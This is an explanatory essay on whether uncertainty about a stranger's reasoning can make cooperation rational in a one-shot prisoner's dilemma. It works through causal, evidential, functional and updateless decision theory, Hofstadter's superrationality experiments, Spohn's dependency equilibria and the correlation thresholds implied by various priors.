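# Whether uncertainty about another player's reasoning makes cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

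## What is the argument for cooperating with a stranger you cannot check?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would rather both cooperate than both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually traced to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom can confess and so convict the other.

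Flood and Dresher's colleagues cooperated in some rounds. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this left open whether defecting is rational in a game played only once. The usual answer is that it is. But some authors argue that, at least in certain cases, a player who does not know how a stranger makes decisions should treat her own choice as evidence about his, and that this evidence can make cooperating rational.

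### The game, and why defecting looks right

Each cell of the table gives two payoffs, the first for the player who picks the row and the second for the player who picks the column.

| | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Technically Exists' blog post *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* derives the same numbers from the prison story by subtracting years in jail from three. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves one year and gets 2. If both confess, each serves two years and gets 1. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and gets 3, while the other serves three years and gets 0. The conversion is somewhat arbitrary, but the numbers should stand for everything a player cares about. Someone who would happily give up 1 so that a stranger could have 2 would need different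 numbers, and so is playing a different game.

If the stranger cooperates, the player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives her one unit more in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same reasoning applies to the stranger, and if both follow it, each gets 1 when each could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player could gain by switching alone.

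The argument for defecting requires each player to know only her own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. She need not know what the stranger wants, whether he is rational, or how he thinks. Anyone who believes that uncertainty about his reasoning matters therefore has to explain how it could affect an argument that doesn't depend on his reasoning.

In this table, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up 1 and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. This makes the later arithmetic easier. The encyclopedia gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose, who owns a red cap but would rather have a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, their payoffs are exactly those in the table. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. If the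 lone defector's payoff were 4 instead of 3, a player who cooperated would give up 2 against a cooperator but still only 1 against a defector.

### What "cannot check" rules out

Game theorists know several ways to get players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of them work by changing the situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) survey the main ones in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. The best known is repetition. If two players expect to meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other first defects and then defect forever. When both care enough about the future, neither gains by departing from this strategy. Reputation has a similar effect through third parties, since a player who cheats one neighbour may find that another has heard about it. Players can also commit themselves in advance, by signing a contract or by taking turns to give up options where the other can see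 it. A computer program that can read its opponent's code can also cooperate on condition that the code matches its own.

Here the players meet only once, nobody else learns what they did, they cannot make binding promises, and neither can inspect the other's reasoning or code before choosing.

The restriction still leaves a player with much general knowledge. She may know that the stranger is human, that he has seen the same payoff table, and that people tend to think about such tables in a handful of ways. But she has no evidence about this stranger in particular, so her beliefs about him come from a prior, the probabilities she assigns to different hypotheses before she gets such evidence. The relevant hypotheses are about his decision procedure, the rule or process he uses to turn a described situation into a choice. It could be a careful calculation, a habit of being nice, a computer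 program or a coin toss.

She also needs conditional probabilities. The probability that he cooperates given that she does is the probability she assigns to both cooperating, divided by the probability she assigns to her own cooperating. She can calculate the probability that he cooperates given that she defects in the same way. The correlation between their choices, written g, is the first probability minus the second. If g is zero, her choice gives no evidence about his, and if g is 1, their choices always match.

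### Playing against an exact copy

Four theories of rational choice differ most clearly in an extreme case, in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe this case in *Functional Decision Theory*. The two players know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Since they will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes in the table above are 2 each and 1 each. Each theory has to determine whether the agent should cooperate.

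**Causal decision theory (CDT)** recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines this as the expected utility given that one *intervenes* to set the act. Intervening removes the influence of the act's usual causes, so the act carries no information about the player's character or about anyone who shares it. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2q, and defecting has 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so the CDT player defects. Her twin does too, and each gets 1.

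A follower of **evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In the formula, she conditions on the act as she would on any other fact she had learned. Given that she cooperates, the twin certainly cooperates, and she gets 2. Given that she defects, he certainly defects, and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates, without supposing that her act causes his.

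**Functional decision theory (FDT).** Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in several places at once. The FDT player chooses as if she were fixing that output everywhere. They compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. Neither affects the other, but one cannot imagine the answer changing on only one of them. The twin runs the same function, so she compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Like a CDT player, she asks what follows from a choice and ignores purely statistical correlations, but she counts logical consequences as well as physical ones.

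Under **updateless decision theory (UDT)**, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from her prior, before she conditions on her observations. Dai (2009) proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai models the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. The agent picks the output that makes those programs run best by her own preferences. If two copies of her face the same dilemma, the world program calls the algorithm twice on the same input and gets the same answer both times. The outcome is better if that answer is to cooperate.

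A UDT player cooperates with her twin because she counts the copy's move as depending on hers. She also doesn't update on what she observes, but MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features and find that a version of CDT that ignores its observations still defects against a twin. Ignoring observations makes no difference in the twin game, since neither copy observes anything that could distinguish one choice from another. It may matter a great deal with a stranger, about whom a player usually knows something.

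The case of the copy links the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person to leave behind a thousand dollars in an open one. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, observed that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner who resembles the player enough serves as such a replica, whether or not anybody uses him to make a prediction. If the million counts as 2 and the thousand as 1, the payoffs also match the table above. Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem since 1969 without settling it, so the copy case has no agreed answer either.

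### From the copy to the stranger

The argument for cooperating with an exact copy extends naturally to strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even an imperfect replica of a player may be more likely to cooperate if she does, and if the correlation is strong enough or the payoffs are favourable enough, she can expect more from cooperating than from defecting. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two AI agents produced by the same learning algorithm on similar data. The agents are not duplicates, but each would be a fair guide to what the other does.

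*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an example of such a case, in which two agents' decisions match 80% of the time. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the FDT agent cooperates. It defects against an agent that does not share its decision function at all. The 80% is an assumption, though, and the difficulty with a stranger is finding a basis for such a figure. MacDermott and colleagues raise a further problem for an FDT player: nobody has yet explained, even in principle, how to discover what depends logically on what. The answer is obvious for a copy of the player, but not for a stranger whose reasoning overlaps with hers only in some respects.

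A comment beneath Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The AIs cannot see each other's source code, and each designer receives their own AI's score. The commenter thinks it reasonable for human players to defect in this game and concludes that they should also build their AIs to defect. The commenter is unhappy, however, that this seems to require an exception to a theory that was supposed to need none. Sharing a decision theory with the opponent is apparently not enough to justify cooperation when neither side can see that they share it.

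*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* considers a player who thinks that a stranger may decide just as she does, but may also decide in some unrelated way. Suppose she gives the first possibility a prior probability of 0.2, and thinks that under the second he cooperates with probability 0.3 whatever she does. If she cooperates, the probability that he does is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If she defects, it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The correlation g is 0.2, the same as the probability she gave to his deciding as she does. Her uncertainty about how he decides makes her choice informative about his, even though she has no evidence about him in particular and cannot influence him under either possibility.

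### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The player is uncertain how the stranger decides.
2. Under her prior over decision procedures, her choice and his are positively correlated.
3. The correlation is large enough for the payoffs at stake.
4. It survives everything she knows at the moment of choosing.
5. A correlation between her choice and his is a reason to act on it, even though neither choice causes the other.

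Therefore she should cooperate.

Premise 1 is empirical and easy to grant for most real encounters. It does depart from textbook game theory, which normally assumes that each player knows the other to be rational. A player who knows that, and who takes rationality to require the dominant move, already knows that the stranger will defect. (Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality starts from the same knowledge and reaches the opposite result, on the ground that rational players should expect to choose alike.)

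Premise 2 combines mathematics with a norm about belief. Given a prior, the probability calculus determines whether the choices correlate, but uncertainty alone doesn't determine which priors are reasonable. A player who thinks the stranger has a 30% chance of cooperating whatever she does is uncertain, yet her g is zero. Believing that the choices are connected also doesn't make them so. A commenter on *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* imagines Alice cooperating because she thinks her decision and Bob's are linked, when in fact Bob always cooperates. Her choice may have been reasonable given her mistaken belief, but she gets 2 when defecting would have given her 3.

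Once g is known, premise 3 can be checked by arithmetic. With the payoffs in this table, g must exceed one half, which is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains. The mixture above gives a g well below that. Premise 4 is largely empirical, because it depends on what the player has learned about herself and about people like the stranger. If she already knows how most people play, her own decision may add little evidence about what the stranger will do.

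Premise 5 is normative, and neither an experiment nor a theorem could establish it alone. A CDT player rejects it and would defect even if g were 1. An EDT player accepts it as it stands, but she can still defect against every stranger she meets if she thinks that her prior makes g too small or that what she already knows has reduced it to zero. An FDT player accepts it only where the correlation arises because both players use the same reasoning, which makes premise 2 harder for her to satisfy.

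## Would rational players choose alike simply because they are rational?

If a player could be sure that a stranger would choose as she does simply because he is rational, she would not need a prior over the ways he might decide. The correlation g would be 1, as it is against an exact copy, and she could cooperate for the same reason. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, calls this the symmetry argument and cites a 1997 paper by Bicchieri and Green on arguments of this kind.

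### From Rapoport to Hofstadter

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport's book *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) and applies it to the payoffs used above. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Both players are completely rational, and each knows everything about the situation, including that the other is rational.
2. The game is symmetric, so they face the same problem.
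3. Rational people facing the same problem reach the same answer, just as two good students do when they work out the same sum.
4. Their choices will therefore match, whatever they turn out to be.
5. If she cooperates, she gets 2. If she defects, she gets 1.

So she should cooperate.

Rapoport did not press the argument and later supported a different solution to the dilemma. Binmore, in a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, still credits him with inventing the argument, which Binmore calls the "Symmetry Fallacy". According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Lawrence Davis defended a version of the argument in 1977 and again in 1985. He tried to show that cooperation is rationally required under certain conditions.

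The best-known version of this argument comes from Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a set of columns for *Scientific American*. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter thinks a valid argument about what to do must likewise lead all rational people to the same answer, since otherwise the answer would be a matter of taste. On this view, either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and a player who sees this need only ask which she would prefer.

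The players must also rely on each other to see it. Hofstadter calls reasoners superrational if they depend on one another's rationality, on one another's depending on it, and so on without end. He also checks whether such players might do better by randomising. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each can expect 1 + p with the payoffs used here, so they do best to cooperate for certain. (Hofstadter's own payoffs give 1 + 3p − p², which is also highest when p is 1.)

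### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tested the idea by sending a letter to twenty friends. Each had to reply with a single C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* would pay each of them $3 for every mutual cooperation, $1 for every mutual defection, $5 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Each player would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter asked them not to consult anyone and to try to earn as much as possible for themselves, without caring whether others got more.

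He expected a majority to cooperate. Instead, fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Several defectors gave some version of the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but concluded that nothing he did would affect the others. Robert Axelrod, well known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game. The cooperators disappointed Hofstadter too, because the reasons they gave him differed from his own. Chris Morgan had decided by tossing a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it, and Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector.

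Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others were thinking the same things he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then took that number as fixed, worked out that defecting paid more, and defected. Hofstadter agrees that defecting is correct for anyone who believes their decision is independent of the others'. In his view, Buresh's mistake was failing to treat his final decision as evidence about the others, as he had treated his wavering.

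Hofstadter concluded in a later column that people who know they are in a common predicament, and still act as if they were alone in it, are irrational even by the standard of their own interests. His evidence was that the defectors received $43 each, when they would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated. But a defector who had switched while the other nineteen kept their choices would have received $18. The two sides disagree about which comparison a rational player should make, and the results can't settle that.

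The trial was also a weak test of superrationality. Hofstadter's letter described the friends as "about equally bright", but he later wished he had also told them that everyone was rational and knew that everyone else was.

A second trial came closer to meeting this condition because the players could read the argument first. Hofstadter invited his readers to enter a lottery as many times as they liked, with a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. He had just explained, for a similar game, why superrational players would each roll a many-sided die and enter only if one particular face came up. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully, so one or two entries would have been about right. More than 2,000 people entered, and some claimed so many entries that the prize was effectively zero. Far too many readers did not follow the argument,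 though nobody knows how many did, because those who rolled a die and lost had no reason to write in.

### Binmore's "fallacy of the twins"

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks the argument goes wrong after step 4. In *Game Theory* (2007), he considers two rational players, Alice and Bob. To compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, Alice must suppose that Bob will do whatever she does. But Bob is rational by assumption, and only one of the two acts is rational. If that act is defecting, Bob will defect, and to imagine Alice cooperating is only to imagine her being irrational. We have to know what rationality requires before we can say what rational players will do, so we cannot use their behaviour to work out what rationality requires.

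Hofstadter would reply that Alice is still working out the answer. Before the schoolgirl finishes her division, she can sensibly think that if she gets 49, the boy will write 49 too. She doesn't need to know which answer is correct to expect their answers to match. Similarly, Alice can expect Bob to reach the same conclusion about the dilemma as she does, whatever it is.

This seems right as far as it goes, but I don't think the analogy can carry the rest of the argument.

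The schoolgirl gets 39 by dividing. Her calculation doesn't depend on the boy getting the same answer, or on her wanting them both to get it. Alice, however, uses the fact that Bob's choice will match hers to pick her own. If she reasoned without that fact, for instance by the dominance argument, she would defect, and so would Bob. Getting from "we will choose alike" to "I should cooperate" therefore requires the further premise that a rational player should judge an act by what it indicates about the other player. CDT players reject that premise, so they can accept everything Hofstadter says about symmetry and still defect.

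Binmore also argues, more briefly, that if the players' choices are correlated at all, they are not choosing independently and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma. But "independently" can mean either that neither choice affects the other or that neither helps predict the other. The schoolchildren do not influence each other, yet anyone who sees one answer can predict the other. The payoff table requires only that neither player's choice affects the other's. One could reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games without any correlation, but a player who believed her choice was correlated with a stranger's would still have to decide what to do.

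### Would the choices still match if she chose differently?

Symmetry may show that the players' choices will match without showing that they would still match if one player chose differently. Two accurate clocks likewise show the same time, but moving the hands of one does not move the hands of the other. Suppose that both players are going to defect. If Alice cooperated instead, she would be departing from the reasoning that made their choices match, and Bob would still defect. Collins rejects the symmetry argument because the choices are causally independent and Alice's cooperating would not make Bob cooperate.

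Binmore makes the same point about elections. A voter may have 10,000 like-minded citizens, but her staying at home won't make them stay at home. Howard mentions an odder case, taken from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved.

A defender can answer that the argument does not require the other player to respond. Someone who sees that one accurate clock shows one o'clock has good reason to think that a second accurate clock does too. An EDT player treats her own choice as this kind of evidence, so she needs only the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does. An FDT player instead imagines the reasoning itself having a different result, which would then be different for both players. Each reply relies on a disputed theory of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formal work by Giacomo Bonanno and others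 has made explicit the assumptions about rationality behind each side's argument, but both sides still have committed defenders.

Alice can use the EDT reply only while she is unsure what she will do. If she is certain that she is rational, and certain that rationality requires defecting, she gives her own cooperation a probability of zero. The probability that Bob cooperates given that she cooperates is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

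### The temptation to switch

Suppose Alice accepts the argument and is confident that Bob does too. She then expects him to cooperate, so she would get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Collins concludes that her decision to cooperate is unstable, because the belief that supports it also gives her a reason to defect.

Hofstadter answers that Bob can have the same second thought. If it persuades her, it will persuade him too, and both will get 1. He compares her to a pupil who is about to seal the wrong answer in an envelope when she notices her mistake. As she corrects it, she also changes her mind about what is in the other pupils' envelopes, though she doesn't think their contents have changed. A player who talks herself into defecting should likewise stop expecting the others to cooperate.

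The reply works if her reason for expecting Bob to cooperate is that he reasons as she does, all the way to the final step, but not if she has some other reason. For example, if she knows that Bob always cooperates out of kindness, she learns nothing new about him by switching to defection, and she gains 1.

### Dependency equilibria

According to the symmetry argument, the players' choices depend on each other, but standard game theory has no solution concept that lets a player take this into account. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares her acts while holding the other's behaviour fixed. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows some dependence, because the players agree on a lottery over pairs of moves and each learns only their own part of the result. But a player deciding whether to play her assigned move still holds fixed what she expects the other to do, so defecting still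 dominates. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only correlated equilibrium, as well as its only Nash equilibrium.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, instead compares the expected payoff of each act *given that the player takes it*. A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the four outcomes under which every act that a player might take has the highest such payoff. Her beliefs about the other player may therefore differ from one act to the next.

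Let r be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and s the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2r to her, and defecting is worth 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s. If she might do either, the two values must be equal, so r − s must be one half. Since r − s is the correlation g, g must exactly equal the cost-benefit threshold of one half. The same is true for him.

One family of equilibria meets this condition with both players equally likely to cooperate. If x is that probability, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

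| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | ½x(1 + x) | ½x(1 − x) |
| **She defects** | ½x(1 − x) | ½(1 − x)(2 − x) |

When x = ½, both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each mismatched outcome has probability 0.125. If she cooperates, he does so with probability 0.75, and she expects a payoff of 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.25, and she again expects 1.5. The same holds for him, so neither player has a reason to prefer one act over the other.

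In general, each player expects 1 + x, so both do better as x rises. At x = 1 both certainly cooperate. Defecting then has a probability of zero, which raises the problem of undefined probabilities again. Spohn deals with it by approaching this case through distributions in which every outcome has some small probability. As x gets closer to 1, r approaches 1 and s approaches one half, so both acts approach a value of 2 and neither player gains by defecting. (There is also a second family, in which the players cooperate with different probabilities that add up to 1. None of its members is better for either player than mutual cooperation.)

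Spohn had the idea 24 years before publishing this paper but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. If each player's choice depends on the other's, there seems to be a causal loop. Spohn replies that two events can be correlated because they share a cause. A player's view of the situation, including her beliefs and desires, causes her choice, and something may have shaped both players' views together. He only sketches this defence, and a full version would need an account of what the shared cause is when two strangers meet.

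Spohn agrees with Davis's conclusion but considers the argument for it too quick, partly because mutual defection also satisfies the principle that players in the same situation act alike. Dependency equilibria partly share this difficulty, since certain defection by both players, at x = 0, is also an equilibrium. Spohn's theory shows that two players can both cooperate while each maximises her own conditional expected payoff, but not that rational players must have the beliefs that make this possible. Selecting the equilibrium that is best for both also requires a further principle.

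### Rational in which sense?

If rationality singles out one act in a symmetric game, two players who are rational in the same sense will both take it. The symmetry argument is right about this, but it doesn't establish which act they will take. Howard points out that assuming players know each other to be rational has no clear meaning until someone defines "rational", which game theory was supposed to do. Shared rationality leads to mutual defection if "rational" means never taking a dominated act, and to mutual cooperation if it means being superrational in Hofstadter's sense.

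A player who knows only that a stranger is rational therefore can't predict what the stranger will do. The stranger may be intelligent and careful, understand the payoffs perfectly, and still defect because he finds the dominance argument convincing. If she cooperates, she then gets 0. Hofstadter picked twenty friends to play for their intelligence, and fourteen of them defected. At least three of the six who cooperated had reasons unrelated to superrationality, so at most three of the twenty cooperated for the reason he had hoped.

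She therefore has to estimate the probability that the stranger reasons as she does. If his choice is otherwise unrelated to hers, this probability equals g, as before, and an EDT player should cooperate only if it is more than one half. A stranger who reasons as she does must estimate the same thing about her. If he thinks she is unlikely to be superrational, he will defect, even though he would have cooperated with someone he knew was superrational.

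In his later column, Hofstadter moved some way from certainty towards estimates of this kind. He tells readers to regard themselves as typical members of a group, because "to sample yourself is to sample the field". Pollsters reason this way, and it does not require anyone to be perfectly rational. But how much a player can learn from a sample of one depends on how alike the members of the group are, and if she knows nothing about the other player, she has to rely on her prior to estimate that likeness.

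## How much correlation is needed, and does ignorance of a stranger supply it?

How alike two players must be depends on the payoffs. As before, the stranger cooperates with probability r if the player cooperates and with probability s if she defects. In the standard table, an EDT player should cooperate when g = r − s is more than one half.

That figure is a special case. Suppose that cooperating costs her c and that his cooperation gives her b, whatever the other player does. Compared with mutual defection, she expects to gain br − c if she cooperates and bs if she defects. Cooperating is therefore better when g, the difference r − s, is more than c/b. His overall chance of cooperating doesn't affect this condition, so it is the same whether she thinks most strangers are kind or ruthless.

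If he is equally likely to match her whichever act she chooses, she needs that chance to be above 75%. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this figure for prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years. (In the main story there, a betrayed prisoner serves four years instead of three, which raises the figure to 80%.)

The average of two conditional chances has to exceed 75%: the chance that he matches her if she cooperates, and the chance that he matches her if she defects. The overall chance that their choices match can exceed 75% even when she should defect. Suppose she thinks that every player, herself included, has a 90% chance of defecting, independently of everyone else. Their choices then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But he has a 10% chance of matching her if she cooperates and a 90% chance if she defects, so the average is only 50%, g is zero, and she should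 defect.

### When the payoffs do not add

Many prisoner's dilemmas have no single cost of cooperating. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. She should cooperate when

(R − S)r − (T − P)s > P − S.

Hofstadter paid his friends $3, $1, $5 and $0 for these four outcomes, so the condition becomes 3r > 1 + 4s. If the other player is equally likely to match either act, the probability of a match must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

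In this game g alone no longer determines whether she should cooperate. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.05, g is 0.45, and she should cooperate because cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting $1.20. If r is 0.95 and s is 0.5, g is still 0.45, but she should defect because cooperating is worth $2.85 and defecting $3. The answer changes because defecting gains her $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector, so she has more reason to defect when he is more likely to cooperate anyway.

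Other payoffs reverse this. *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), a paper on games in which players treat their own acts as evidence about others, assigns 8 to mutual cooperation, 4 to mutual defection, 10 to defecting alone and 0 to cooperating alone. Cooperating again requires a matching probability above 5/7. But defecting gains her 4 against a defector and only 2 against a cooperator, so confidence that the stranger will cooperate makes cooperating easier to justify.

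### Other things that count towards the threshold

Payoff tables often list only money or years in prison, but the player may also care somewhat about the stranger. Let k be the value to her of one unit of his payoff. In the standard table, her cooperating gives him 2, which is worth 2k to her, and it is also evidence that he will cooperate, which is worth 2g. She gives up 1 by cooperating, so she should cooperate if k + g is more than about one half.

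The sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating because it ignores the 1 he pays if he cooperates, which she minds a little. The exact condition is k + g − kg/2 > 1/2. If k alone is above one half, she should cooperate with anyone, and she is not really in a prisoner's dilemma.

The correlation can have two parts, one from the likeness between the players and one from the stranger's prediction of what she will do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate, and that he expects her to cooperate 60% of the time if she will and 40% of the time if she won't. His prediction then adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to g. If the direct correlation and k are both 0.25, the sum is 0.58 (0.54 by the exact formula). She should cooperate, although none of the three terms would be enough alone.

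These two parts can overlap. A habit of kindness that grew out of years of dealing with kind people already contains a sort of prediction. The overlap does no harm as long as she doesn't count the same link twice. With a stranger who has never heard of her, the prediction part is probably small, since he can predict only what people in general, or people like himself, tend to do. Most of the correlation then has to come from her prior.

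### Uncertainty without correlation

A player can be as uncertain as possible about a stranger and still have a g of zero. Suppose she thinks that he cooperates with some fixed probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She then estimates a one-half chance that he cooperates. If she also thinks that whatever fixes his probability has nothing to do with her, that estimate is the same whichever move she chooses. Her expected payoff is therefore 1 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects.

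*A Case for Cooperation* objects that two people's choices are hardly ever independent. The players may share values, experiences or ideas about loyalty, and these common causes produce a correlation as long as nobody observes them. This is plausible, but it only shows that g is unlikely to be exactly zero. Choices with a correlation of 0.02 aren't independent either, and the essay itself finds that cooperating has the higher expected payoff only above some threshold.

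Uncertainty can lead to cooperation in a different way if players do not always choose the better act. Velu, Iyer and Gair (2012), in *A Reason for Unreason*, assume that a player chooses each act with a probability proportional to its expected payoff. If both players do this in the standard table and predict each other correctly, they can each cooperate a quarter of the time, since cooperating is then worth 0.5 and defecting 1.5. Neither player's choice is evidence about the other's. Defecting is still the better choice, though the rule may describe people well. Adding 1 to every payoff normally leaves the game unchanged, but under this rule it raises the rate of cooperation from 25% to 39%.

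### The chance that he runs her procedure

The simplest prior with a positive g is the mixture described earlier. With probability α the stranger decides just as she does, and otherwise he cooperates with probability q whatever she does. Here g equals α, so α must exceed one half to favor cooperation in the standard table.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, build a theory of behaviour in games on this mixture. Each player has her own α, and her q must match how often people actually cooperate. When defecting gains a player the same amount whether the other player cooperates or defects, the players who cooperate are those with an α above a cutoff that does not depend on q. For the standard table, this cutoff is one half. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it rises from one third if everyone else defects to one half if everyone else cooperates.

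Daley and Sadowski treat α as a measure of error, because their players act as if their own choices influenced the other player when they don't. But Daley and Sadowski note that followers of EDT would behave the same way without believing this, so the arithmetic applies to them too. It doesn't determine what value of α is reasonable for an EDT player.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a replica with different hair or tastes in food would do just as well as an exact one, because only the way the players decide such dilemmas has to match. A stranger could meet that requirement more easily, but two people can share a decision theory and still choose differently. If she and the stranger both follow EDT, but she thinks they are alike and he thinks they are not, she will cooperate and he will defect.

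So he must follow a similar decision theory, form beliefs in much the same way as she does, and have evidence that leads him to similar conclusions, including about her. If she gives each of these conditions an independent probability of 0.8, all three hold with probability 0.51, which is barely enough. At 0.75 each, the probability is 0.42. The conditions are probably not independent, since people who reason alike in one respect often do so in others, but she still cannot use the share of people who follow her decision theory as her α.

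It is debatable whether the two players must reach their beliefs in the same way for their choices to be correlated. Suppose they hold the same beliefs and apply the same decision theory, but reached those beliefs by unrelated routes. One can argue that the routes are irrelevant, because the same rule applied to the same beliefs gives the same choice. But if she had weighed the evidence differently and concluded that they were not alike, he would not have done the same. The answer seems to depend on what she is still unsure about. His choice will match hers if her beliefs are settled and she is only working out what follows from them, but it may not if she is still working out what to believe.

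### Her own choice as a sample of one

The mixture treats likeness as all or nothing. A player might instead think of herself and the stranger as two members of a population in which an unknown share cooperates. Her own choice is then a small piece of evidence about that share, and so about his choice.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference as the false consensus effect, in which people who have an opinion or habit tend to think it is more common than people without it do. Many regarded it as a mistake. In one experiment, researchers asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" Dawes (1999) recounts in *A message from psychologists to economists* that those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would do so, while those who refused estimated 29%.

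The two averages cannot both be right, but Dawes points out that the two groups had different evidence. If one person draws a blue chip from a bag of unknown contents and another draws a red one, they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one draw should not change an estimate, neither should the next, and nobody could learn anything even from 100,000 draws. One could object that a person is not, from her own point of view, a random draw from the student body. Dawes replies that her own answer is no less evidence about the other students than the previous student's answer would be.

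In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) consider an urn with 100 chips, each red or blue. All 101 possible numbers of blue chips are equally likely at the start. Drawing a blue chip makes urns with more blue chips more likely, which raises the chance that another draw is blue from 50% to 67%. For large populations, they take a simple formula from a 1989 paper by Dawes, in which the chance of blue after k blue chips in n draws is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

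The same formula applies with cooperators in place of blue chips. It gives r = 2/3 if the player cooperates and s = 1/3 if she defects, so g is 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 4/3 and defecting is worth 5/3. A player who starts with this uniform prior should therefore defect in the standard table, even though she treats her choice as evidence.

The result extends to a family of priors called Beta distributions. Each has two positive numbers, u and v, which work rather like cooperators and defectors she has already seen. The chance that the stranger cooperates is (u + 1)/(u + v + 1) if she does and u/(u + v + 1) if she doesn't, so

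g = 1/(u + v + 1).

The uniform prior has u = v = 1. For g to exceed one half, u + v must be less than 1. Such a prior puts most of its weight on cases where almost everyone cooperates or almost everyone defects.

The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they want to assume little about an unknown proportion, has u = v = ½. It gives r = ¾, s = ¼ and g = ½, so both acts are worth 1.5 and the player is indifferent. These are the same probabilities as in Spohn's equilibrium at x = ½. Every equilibrium in Spohn's first family corresponds to a Beta prior with u = x and v = 1 − x.

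The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways to represent ignorance, but they imply quite different beliefs about people. The probability that the share of cooperators is below one tenth or above nine tenths is 20% under the uniform prior and 41% under the Jeffreys prior. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because it gives consistent results however the unknown proportion is expressed, but that is not evidence that populations tend to be nearly unanimous about prisoner's dilemmas.

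More generally, for any prior over the share of cooperators, g is the variance of the share divided by m(1 − m), where m is the share's average. The denominator is the largest variance that a share with this average can have, which it reaches only if the player is certain that either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. In the standard table, the player should therefore cooperate only if their prior gives the share more than half of this maximum variance.

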